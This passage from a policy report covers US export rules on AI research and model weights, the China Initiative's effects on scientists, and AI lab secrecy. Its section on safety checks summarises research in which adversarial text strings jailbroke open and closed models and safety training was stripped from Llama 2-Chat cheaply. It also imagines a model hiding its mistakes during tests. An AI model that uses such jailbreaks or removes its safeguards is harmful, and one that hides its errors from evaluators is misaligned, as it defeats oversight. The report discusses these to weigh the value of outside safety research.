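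For research that met all four criteria but did not need to be secret, the panel proposed a "gray area" with milder limits. The funding contract could bar citizens of certain countries from working on the project and give the government 60 days to ask for changes to a paper, but the university would keep the right to publish. Corson's main example was an area of microelectronics where campus research was merging into chip production. Everywhere else, the panel preferred "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead by inventing faster.

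### The 1985 directive

President Reagan made this preference official policy in September 1985 with a directive known as NSDD-189, whose title is *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes product design and other work that companies or governments ordinarily keep private.

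Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency funding the research must classify it. The agency must consider whether to do so before awarding the money, so that a professor knows the terms and can refuse them. Agencies may not restrict unclassified research unless a statute allows it.

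Reagan's rule is simpler than Corson's scheme because it has no grey area between open and classified research. An official mildly worried about a project generally has to classify it or leave it alone. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), Harold Relyea, who wrote a book on secrecy in science, thought the directive reflected the Corson report imperfectly. The missing grey area is one clear difference. Reagan's rule protects researchers from vague restrictions, but it gives the government no moderate option for research like Corson's chip example.

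The directive also covers only federally funded work. Companies pay for most frontier AI research themselves, so the export regulations matter more for them.

### Fundamental research under today's export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* applies a similar principle to everyone. The export rules don't cover the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons. A company's researchers can qualify on the same terms as a university's.

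Results can keep the exemption even if a sponsor checks them before publication for patentable inventions or its own confidential data, or if researchers voluntarily submit a paper for government review. But if a sponsor can block publication for other reasons, the results lose the exemption until that restriction ends.

The exemption covers what researchers discover, but not controlled information that someone gives them to work with. If a chipmaker shares confidential details of its production process with a professor, she may need a licence before she shows them to a Chinese student, even if the two intend to publish everything they find. This licence requirement comes from the deemed export rule, which also limits what companies may show their foreign staff.

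The deemed export rule covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Export*. Officials treat such a release as an export to the person's country of nationality, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*. Permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt.

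Publishing something does not always exempt it from export controls. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) kept some published encryption software under control, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) did the same for files posted online that a machine can use to make a gun. BIS could try to write a similar exception for AI, but Corson's panel noted that the Constitution limits how far the government can restrain scientific communication.

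### How the rules treat three kinds of AI research

If a professor in Michigan and her Chinese doctoral student find a way to train language models with 30 per cent less computing power and plan to publish it, they can work together, post the paper online and present it in Beijing without a licence. A federal agency that funded the work should have decided before making the grant whether the subject needed to be secret. The professor could still receive a secrecy order like Davida's if she applied for a patent.

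If an AI company discovers the same method and decides to keep it proprietary, the method immediately becomes subject to the export rules, provided they cover that kind of technology. BIS also considers what the technology is and who will receive it, so not every foreign engineer needs a licence to see the method. General training methods for language models don't appear to be on the control list, but the company would still need a licence to send the method to a firm on the Entity List. In practice, the company relies mostly on its own security and on trade secret law, which prosecutors used against Linwei Ding, to protect the method.

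A company can end the restriction on a proprietary method by publishing it, so for most AI research, companies draw the line between open and protected, mainly for business reasons. Their choice may suit national security when a method is valuable enough to hide from competitors, but it may not when a company publishes to attract talented staff.

The third case is a model whose developer has published its weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-oss-20b. A laboratory in Shanghai may download that model as freely as one in Chicago. The developer can still keep its training data and methods secret, so an open-weight company may have much to protect from theft.

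### What open weights change for intelligence services

Copying weights that a company has published isn't theft, so an intelligence service has no reason to guard them or investigate who copied them. It also can't get them back, because the company can remove the file from its own website but can't delete the copies other people have made.

To be useful, an intelligence service has to act before the weights are released. It could tell the company what it knows about foreign military interest in a particular ability, and the company could remove that ability or delay publication. The service could also help protect the weights until the release date, because a rival who steals them early gets a head start.

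After a model is published, an intelligence service can study what foreign programmes do with it. Intercepts and informants can help the service find out, for example, whether a military laboratory has adapted the model for planning drone attacks, and whose chips it runs on. The service can also download Chinese open-weight models and test them on its own computers, which is a better way to learn about their abilities than any secret report.

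Open weights can also weaken the protection of closed models. If American companies are right that Moonshot trained its models on Claude's answers, publishing those models' weights would give everyone some abilities that Anthropic tried to keep behind a paid service.

### The short-lived control on closed weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule). It contained the first American export control on AI models, according to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025). The control covered the closed weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would need about 290 days to perform that many.

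Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that exporting such weights would have required a licence for any destination. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could have used an exception if they stored the weights under specified security conditions. Officials would normally have refused licences for customers based elsewhere.

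The control left out published weights, as is usual for published technology. It also left out closed models less powerful than the most powerful open one. This makes sense, because guarding a model achieves little when a rival can download a better one.

Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that BIS measured a model's power by the number of operations used to train it. If the largest open model had been trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt from the control, even if it worked far better. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened the American control by publishing a model trained with enough operations.

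Better training methods would also have made the threshold less effective. If they had kept halving the computing power needed about every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, a lab could have matched a 10^26-operation model 16 months later with only 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and the control would not have covered the new model. BIS could have lowered the threshold, but it would then also have covered many models that were less capable.

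The rule also applied to models trained abroad on chips subject to American export controls. Simpson Thacher points out that a Chinese company would have needed an American licence to transfer such a model to another Chinese company inside China. BIS would rarely have learned of such a transfer without an informant or an intercepted message.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury noted that, in the meantime, companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it.

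### The law in December 2026

A November 2026 BIS rule restricted remote access to chips and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. The Vanguard USA quotes the bureau as saying the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

The United States now has no export control specifically for model weights. Closed weights are still proprietary technology, so general restrictions, such as the one on supplying firms on the Entity List, can apply to them, and stealing them remains a crime. But the old rule's conditions for storing closed weights abroad no longer apply, and developers can still publish weights for anyone to download. BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027, National Law Review reports, so the details could change.

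### The case for moving the line

People who want tighter limits can point out that AI research is quickly put to use. A lab may read about a training method and begin testing it the same day, whereas Soviet engineers needed years to turn stolen papers into a radar. Corson's panel itself treated a short time between science and its application as one of its four reasons for restricting research.

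Most AI papers would still fail the panel's fourth condition, because American labs are rarely the only source. Chinese companies publish their own methods and weights, as do researchers in many countries with looser controls than the United States. A training method known only to one or two American labs might meet all four conditions, but those labs probably keep it secret already, so a new limit on papers would mostly affect less valuable ideas.

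Military use is a better reason for restricting particular projects than for restricting whole fields. A method for training drones to recognise tanks can be secret while general work on image recognition stays open. The Reagan directive already allows this when the government pays for the research. Keeping a project secret is harder when a private company funds the work itself, because the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Officials who want power over such projects need to ask Congress for it, as Carey wanted them to do for cryptography.

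China also doesn't offer equal access. It requires some leading AI researchers to get permission before they travel, while Chinese laboratories can read almost everything Americans publish. Similar complaints about the Soviet Union were partly justified. Deutch and colleagues found that more information flowed to the Soviets than came back, but they attributed this to the American lead in science. They also found that American participants in the exchanges brought home significant intelligence on Soviet military technology.

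That reply is weaker for papers and weights than for personal contacts, because Americans could keep downloading Chinese models even if American companies stopped publishing theirs, unless China retaliated. A better reason not to copy Chinese secrecy is that it might harm American research.

### The case for keeping it

Openness lets researchers build on one another's work without waiting for permission. Corson's panel accepted that rivals would learn from American papers because it thought American industry could put new ideas to use faster. The United States still has this kind of advantage in AI, since its labs have far more advanced chips to use with a new method. But a method that reduces the need for chips may help a country that lacks them do things it couldn't do before, so the panel's reasoning is weaker for papers on efficient training than for most others.

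Openness also allows outside scrutiny. Wallerstein noted that American businesses needed strong encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy in cryptography could have damaged the security it was supposed to protect. Independent researchers can look for dangerous behaviour in an open-weight model without asking its developer. A closed lab can instead invite selected outsiders to test its model, which keeps the weights safe, but it may leave out the critics most likely to find something embarrassing.

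Supporters of openness also argue that ideas spread anyway. Carey pointed out that atomic secrecy did not stop other countries from building nuclear weapons, and AI researchers change jobs far more freely than wartime physicists did. But delaying a rival can still be useful, because a rival with outdated methods needs more computing power for the same result. That is a good reason for labs to protect their best unpublished methods, but not to censor universities, where students, visitors and conference audiences would probably spread an idea long before a reviewer had finished assessing it.

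On balance, the present line works well for research papers. Open weights are a harder case, because one release can give others the product of months of computing. Voluntary review might work better for them than for papers. Wallerstein thought the NSA's arrangement depended on a small field, fewer than 100 papers a year and an agency that understood the subject. The field of open weights is similarly small, with only a handful of American companies publishing weights close to the frontier. Under current export rules, these companies could submit a model for government review without losing the exemption for published research. But such a review could not prevent a Chinese release, and it would have to finish before the company's planned launch.

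## What protective measures cost research

American law does not restrict the publication of most scientific papers, so few researchers are ever censored. Security policy is more likely to affect them through a disclosure form, a refused visa or a visit from the FBI. Most of the evidence on how these measures harm research comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022, and from a parallel inquiry into medical research grants. Little of it concerns AI directly.

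### Whom the China Initiative prosecuted

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in late 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage, and named universities among the places under threat. He had some grounds for concern. According to the Department of Justice (2021), about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60 per cent of trade-secret cases had some link to China. Both figures count prosecutions, so they would also rise if investigators looked harder at China.

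The department never published a complete list of the initiative's cases, so journalists at MIT Technology Review built a database. By late 2021 they had found 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly nine in ten of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers ordinary theft of trade secrets as well as theft for a foreign state. Another 23 cases concerned "research integrity", which usually meant that an academic had allegedly hidden links to a Chinese institution. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, a low rate partly because many of the others were abroad or still awaiting trial.

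The professors' cases had mixed results. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying to the FBI about his Chinese ties and of hiding income that a Chinese university had paid him. Anming Hu won an acquittal in September 2021, after prosecutors failed to show that he had misled NASA. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, in January 2022, 371 days after his arrest. By then his laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed.

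Rowe, a legal scholar writing in the *William & Mary Law Review*, found that almost all the professors whose cases she studied were convicted of some crime, but that none had been charged with economic espionage, the offence the initiative was meant to stop.

Kim (2021), in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, examined cases under the act for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. He found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged and significantly less likely to be convicted, according to Guo (2021), in *US unfairly targeting Chinese over industrial spying, says report*. One would expect a lower conviction rate if prosecutors were charging Chinese defendants on weaker evidence.

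An earlier study in the *Cardozo Law Review*, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, concedes that its data can't rule out a real increase in espionage by Chinese Americans after 2009, and that a defendant who isn't convicted may still be guilty. Charging rates alone therefore can't settle the question. The gap in convictions is better evidence of a problem, though spying is also hard to prove when the witnesses and documents are in China.

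### Why it ended, and what came after

Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the initiative in February 2022 after a months-long review. He still considered the Chinese government a serious threat but had concluded that the initiative was "not the right approach", WFDD (2022) reported. He thought the department had helped create a "harmful perception" that it used a lower standard for people with ties to China by grouping cases under one country's name, according to The Washington Times (2022). He did not concede that the perception was true. Axios' *DOJ ends China Initiative after racial profiling accusations* (2022) quotes him as saying that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions.

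*The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022) was harsher. Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, saw "scant evidence" that the crimes uncovered had been worth the expense and heartache, and very little evidence that any trade secrets had reached China early. By contrast, *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes an elaborate Chinese espionage system that includes technology transfer disguised as collaboration, and recommends that Washington disrupt it. The report also accepts that the movement of talent is legitimate and even useful.

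They disagree partly about how far the prosecutions deterred professors from passing on confidential work, which nobody has measured. Court records wouldn't include people who were deterred. The harm to research is easier to measure because frightened scientists answer surveys and their papers appear in databases. The published evidence therefore covers the harm somewhat better than the benefit, although a programme that mostly prosecuted paperwork offences probably deterred more of those than spying.

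Congress came close to ordering a revival of the China Initiative. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package whose accompanying report included an instruction for the Justice Department to restore the initiative's policies. Tom Cole, the committee's Republican chair, said this was necessary to counter Chinese technology theft. Eighty-two groups backed a letter of protest from lawmakers, and Congress removed the instruction in January 2026 (Samson, 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*).

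By June 2026, some lawyers thought the policy had returned without the name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now at a private law firm, spoke of a "China Initiative 2.0" and a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers with links to China, most of which had led to no charges so far (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). He was describing his own clients at an event held by an advocacy group, so his remark suggests a change but doesn't show how large it is. Clay Zhu, another lawyer at the event, said the authorities had moved from criminal prosecution to civil enforcement, which attracts less attention (NextShark, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*).

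The criminal cases that followed have mostly concerned biology. Youhuang Xiang, a researcher at Indiana University, spent four months in detention over *E. coli* material, pleaded guilty in April 2026 and was then deported. In a Michigan case, a prosecutor admitted in court that there was no evidence of malice, according to Zhang Mengran in China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily*. Federal prosecutors say strict enforcement protects American agriculture. According to a summary in Taiwan's United Daily News, *Science* quoted plant scientists who said the fungus in another Michigan case was already widespread in the United States.

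The same reports say officers sealed the Indiana laboratory of Roger Innes, who had testified that the material was harmless. The closure disrupted the work of 40 to 50 other researchers in the building. The university said the Agriculture Department had requested the closure, which the department denied. Innes called it retaliation. Nobody has established that, but the conflicting explanations would worry anyone thinking of testifying for a colleague.

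### What frightened scientists say

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023) reports the best-known survey of the initiative's effects. Between December 2021 and March 2022, 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities responded. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65 per cent worried about collaborating with China, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more.

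The sample was not random. The researchers ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, and frightened people had more reason to reply. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the likely biases exaggerate the harm. Fear would still be widespread even if frightened scientists were, say, twice as likely to answer as the rest. In that case, the true share who felt unsafe would be about 56 per cent instead of 72, and the share who had considered leaving would be about 44 per cent instead of 61.

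How much of this the initiative caused is less clear. The survey followed two years of hostility towards Asian Americans during the pandemic, and 83 per cent of respondents had been insulted outside work in the previous year. As reasons for feeling unsafe, 67 per cent chose government investigations and 65 per cent chose anti-Asian hate and violence. Scientists who had been insulted were more likely to want to leave, but fear of doing research and feeling unwelcome still predicted wanting to leave after adjusting for the insults.

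Of the 445 scientists who meant to avoid federal grants, 84 per cent feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. This suggests that clear instructions and a chance to correct errors before anyone calls a prosecutor would address that fear without dropping any spying case. Emily Weinstein, an analyst at Georgetown University, argued in Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) that officials should handle research integrity separately from espionage.

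Thinking about leaving is also different from leaving. Departures of China-born scientists rose by 75 per cent after the initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Samson puts annual departures at 900 in 2010 and more than 2,600 in 2021. But the increase started long before the initiative. Xie and colleagues found that by 2018, four to five times as many junior scientists were returning to China each year as in 2005–2010, and by 2021, five to six times as many in most fields. Rising salaries and growing laboratories in China, and the growing number of Chinese scientists abroad, probably account for most of the rise over the whole period, though the initiative may have sped it up.

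### What happened to their work

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used research output to study the effects of investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In August 2018 the NIH director wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign support, and by July 2021 the inquiries had reached at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions. About 90 per cent of the cases involved China. At least 54 researchers reportedly lost their jobs, and the inquiries found omissions in grant reports, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank.

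Jia and colleagues compared how output changed after 2018 for two groups of American life scientists: 35,140 who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general shortage of grants.

Jia and colleagues estimate that scientists with Chinese partners earned about 10 per cent fewer citations after the investigations than would otherwise be expected, adjusting for ethnicity and earlier productivity. The number of papers fell by only about 2 per cent. The unadjusted averages show a similar loss. Citations to a year's papers fell from 342 to 128 per scientist (63 per cent) for those with Chinese partners, and from 106 to 44 (58 per cent) for the others. Both fell steeply because newer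 papers have had less time to collect citations. If the first group's citations had fallen in the same proportion as the second's, its average would have been about 143, roughly 11 per cent of which was lost.

The drop in citations is harder to interpret than the drop in papers, because Jia and colleagues can't tell whether the work got worse or other scientists became less willing to cite it. *Building a Wall Around Science*, a 2024 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, documents a sharp fall in how often scientists in China cite American research. Americans with many Chinese contacts would lose the most citations from this fall, even if their work was as good as before. The true loss of quality is therefore probably less than 10 per cent.

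The pandemic is the other complication, because China's strict controls closed laboratories that some Americans relied on. But the gap opened in 2019, before COVID-19, and was largest in the fields that depended most on NIH money and Chinese collaboration. It was no larger at universities known to have had an investigation, which is more consistent with general fear among researchers than with the direct effects of losing a grant.

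Interviews with 12 scientists help explain how the damage spread. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them nearly closed their laboratory. Others had voluntarily given up Chinese projects because any mistake in reporting them now seemed dangerous, and so lost access to equipment and a source of good graduate students. The study's affected group contained about 160 people for every scientist known to be under investigation, so a small average loss across the group could add up to far more than the losses in the investigated cases.

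*Pandora's Box* reports that in 2024 Monica Bertagnolli, then director of the NIH, acknowledged that government actions had unintentionally created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian researchers. Some scientists thought the statement didn't go far enough.

### AI researchers, visas and university checks

The medical figures can't simply be applied to AI, where many of the best researchers work for companies and need no NIH grant. But AI depends even more on people from China. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Any measure that makes Chinese researchers unwelcome therefore affects the largest group of these researchers.

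Some scientists have left America. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he would return to China, and now leads Peking University's AI institute. A widely shared article on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending back scientists like him. Such cases don't seem typical. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025, despite the initiative, the pandemic and a trade war.

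The greater loss may be students who never arrive. In 2020 students from China earned 17 per cent of American doctorates in science and engineering, and about 87 per cent of such graduates stay to work, according to Xie and colleagues. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, according to Chemistry World's *US–China tensions appear to be damaging countries’ science, analysis finds*. Neither COVID-19 nor the later visa disputes can explain that fall. Many of these students went to other English-speaking countries, so American laboratories lost them, but they did not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

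Visa policy since then has been erratic. A 2020 proclamation barred graduate students with ties to universities that support China's military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" visas of Chinese students, including those in "critical fields". Two weeks later Trump said Chinese students were welcome as part of a trade truce, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. A student choosing where to spend five or six years on a doctorate can't plan around statements that change within weeks, even if officials never carry out the threats.

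The security case for visa screening is strongest when the screening targets a particular background, such as time at a military research institute. A ban on a whole nationality keeps out a few spies along with thousands of useful researchers. It also helps keep Chinese researchers in China, as Beijing's own travel restrictions do.

Universities screen differently, under rules that concern conduct and apply to everyone. A 2021 presidential memorandum, NSPM-33, standardised what federal grant applicants must disclose about foreign jobs and funding, and required the largest research universities to set up security programmes. A 2022 law barred people in certain foreign talent programmes from federal grants. Complying mostly takes time. Jia's interviewees described frequent consultations with administrators about rules that kept changing, and some chose between American grants and Chinese partners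 to avoid the trouble. Small projects are the easiest to drop, including those that pose no risk.

### Why AI labs publish less

AI companies have become much more secretive, probably mostly for reasons other than protecting technology from China. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, data and training method out of its technical report, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". No American export rule then restricted such details. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Researchers there told the newspaper that the aim was to keep an advantage over competitors.

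Whom a company hides information from helps show whether its motive is security or commercial advantage. A security rule aimed at China would let an American lab share a training method with an American university or rival, but labs also keep such methods from one another. xAI, for example, went to court over secrets that had allegedly gone to OpenAI. Without any security rules, companies would still have most of their reasons for secrecy.

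Commercial and security motives for withholding research do get mixed. An executive who wants to hold back a paper for commercial reasons can cite foreign spying as a more acceptable reason, and intelligence services strengthen that argument when they advise labs to divide up their secrets. There is no good public estimate of how many papers each motive has suppressed. An assessment of security policy should count only the restrictions it adds, such as tighter limits on which employees can see methods that a company already kept private.

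Protective measures also hinder researchers outside the leading labs more than those inside them. A researcher at a leading lab can still read her colleagues' unpublished work and use a huge number of chips, while a doctoral student at a university can do neither and may spend a year rediscovering a method that several companies already use.

### When secrecy makes AI harder to check

Safety researchers have a particular reason to object to closed models. They often need to examine a model's weights, compare training runs or alter its internal calculations to find out why it deceives a user or helps with a dangerous request. Outsiders can usually only type questions and read answers.

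Work on open-weight models has exposed weaknesses in closed ones. In 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues used the weights of small open models to compute strings of seemingly meaningless text that made the models answer harmful requests. To do this, they had to measure how each change of word altered the model's probabilities, which a customer of a closed model can't easily see. The same strings worked, at varying rates, on ChatGPT and other closed systems. Without open weights, the researchers would have found the flaw much more slowly, and perhaps the companies that needed to fix it would have too.

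Tight compartments can cause a similar problem inside a lab. One team might see a model hide its mistakes during programming tests, while another sees it do the same in biology. Each may dismiss the behaviour as a quirk of its own test. Someone who read both reports would recognise a pattern, but the rules may give that access only to a few senior people who are busy with a product launch.

Close ties with intelligence services could also weaken public oversight. A lab can't repeat classified warnings to journalists or customers, and employees with security clearances risk prosecution if they reveal secrets. Until Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, secrecy rules similarly prevented internet companies from telling customers how many orders for data they received. A lab that depends on an agency for warnings may also hesitate to criticise it, and the agency may prefer not to embarrass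 a useful partner. Congress's intelligence committees can ask questions, but they do much of their work in private.

Defenders of strict security reply that theft removes safeguards as well as secrecy. The developer of a closed model can ban accounts, filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous, but can do none of this with a stolen copy. The effects of training a model to refuse harmful requests are part of the weights, so a stolen copy keeps them, but a thief can remove them. In 2023 Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of an open model, Llama 2-Chat 13B, for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities.

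This is a strong argument for guarding weights, because the outsiders who would gain access through a theft would be the worst choice of safety testers. It is a much weaker argument for keeping testers out, since a lab can let a visiting researcher run experiments on the weights inside its own network without letting her copy the file, using the same kind of software that RAND recommends for employees. The visitor would still need the lab's permission, so someone other than the lab should have a say in who gets it and whether they may publish their findings. The argument also does not justify hiding test results, because a report that a model deceives its users 3 per cent of the time would be of almost no use to a thief.

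### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What it protects | Main cost to research |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding a few files, such as weights | A finished model | Slower work for staff who use the files; supervised access for outside testers |
| Limiting access to a project | Unpublished methods | Duplicated work, and fewer people who might notice a mistake or a danger |
| Screening people by conduct | Files and methods, against insiders of any origin | Investigators' time, some loss of privacy and false alarms |
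| Screening people by nationality | Little that the other measures leave exposed | Lost recruits and partners, and fear among a large innocent group |

Protecting weight files provides the most security relative to the disruption it causes, because a lab can severely restrict copying without changing what its researchers study or whom they work with. The disruption grows quickly only as a lab approaches SL5, which cuts the model off from customers.

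Limits on a project harm research more because ideas improve when people discuss them. They are worthwhile for a method that gives a lab a lead and rivals are unlikely to find soon. They make less sense for a whole department, or for a method that much of the industry already uses under another name. An end date would help, since a secret about training methods may lose most of its value within a year or two, and the restriction may otherwise continue out of habit.

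The American experience shows that checks on conduct can still be unfair, depending on which conduct is checked. The NIH asked about undisclosed foreign support, and nearly all the cases involved China. Scientists of Chinese descent had more ties to report and so more chances to make a mistake. A check for uploads like Ding's covers conduct much closer to the theft itself.

A Chinese engineer may face pressure that a Canadian one doesn't, because Beijing can threaten relatives in China and a 2017 law obliges Chinese citizens to assist its intelligence work. This is a serious argument for screening by nationality, but nearly all the people such a screen flags would be innocent, as with any screen for something so rare. Screening would also discourage an engineer under pressure from asking for help, because admitting to a threat against her parents could end her career. A confidential contact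 who can protect her job would be more useful, both to her and to counterintelligence officers trying to find out who made the threat.
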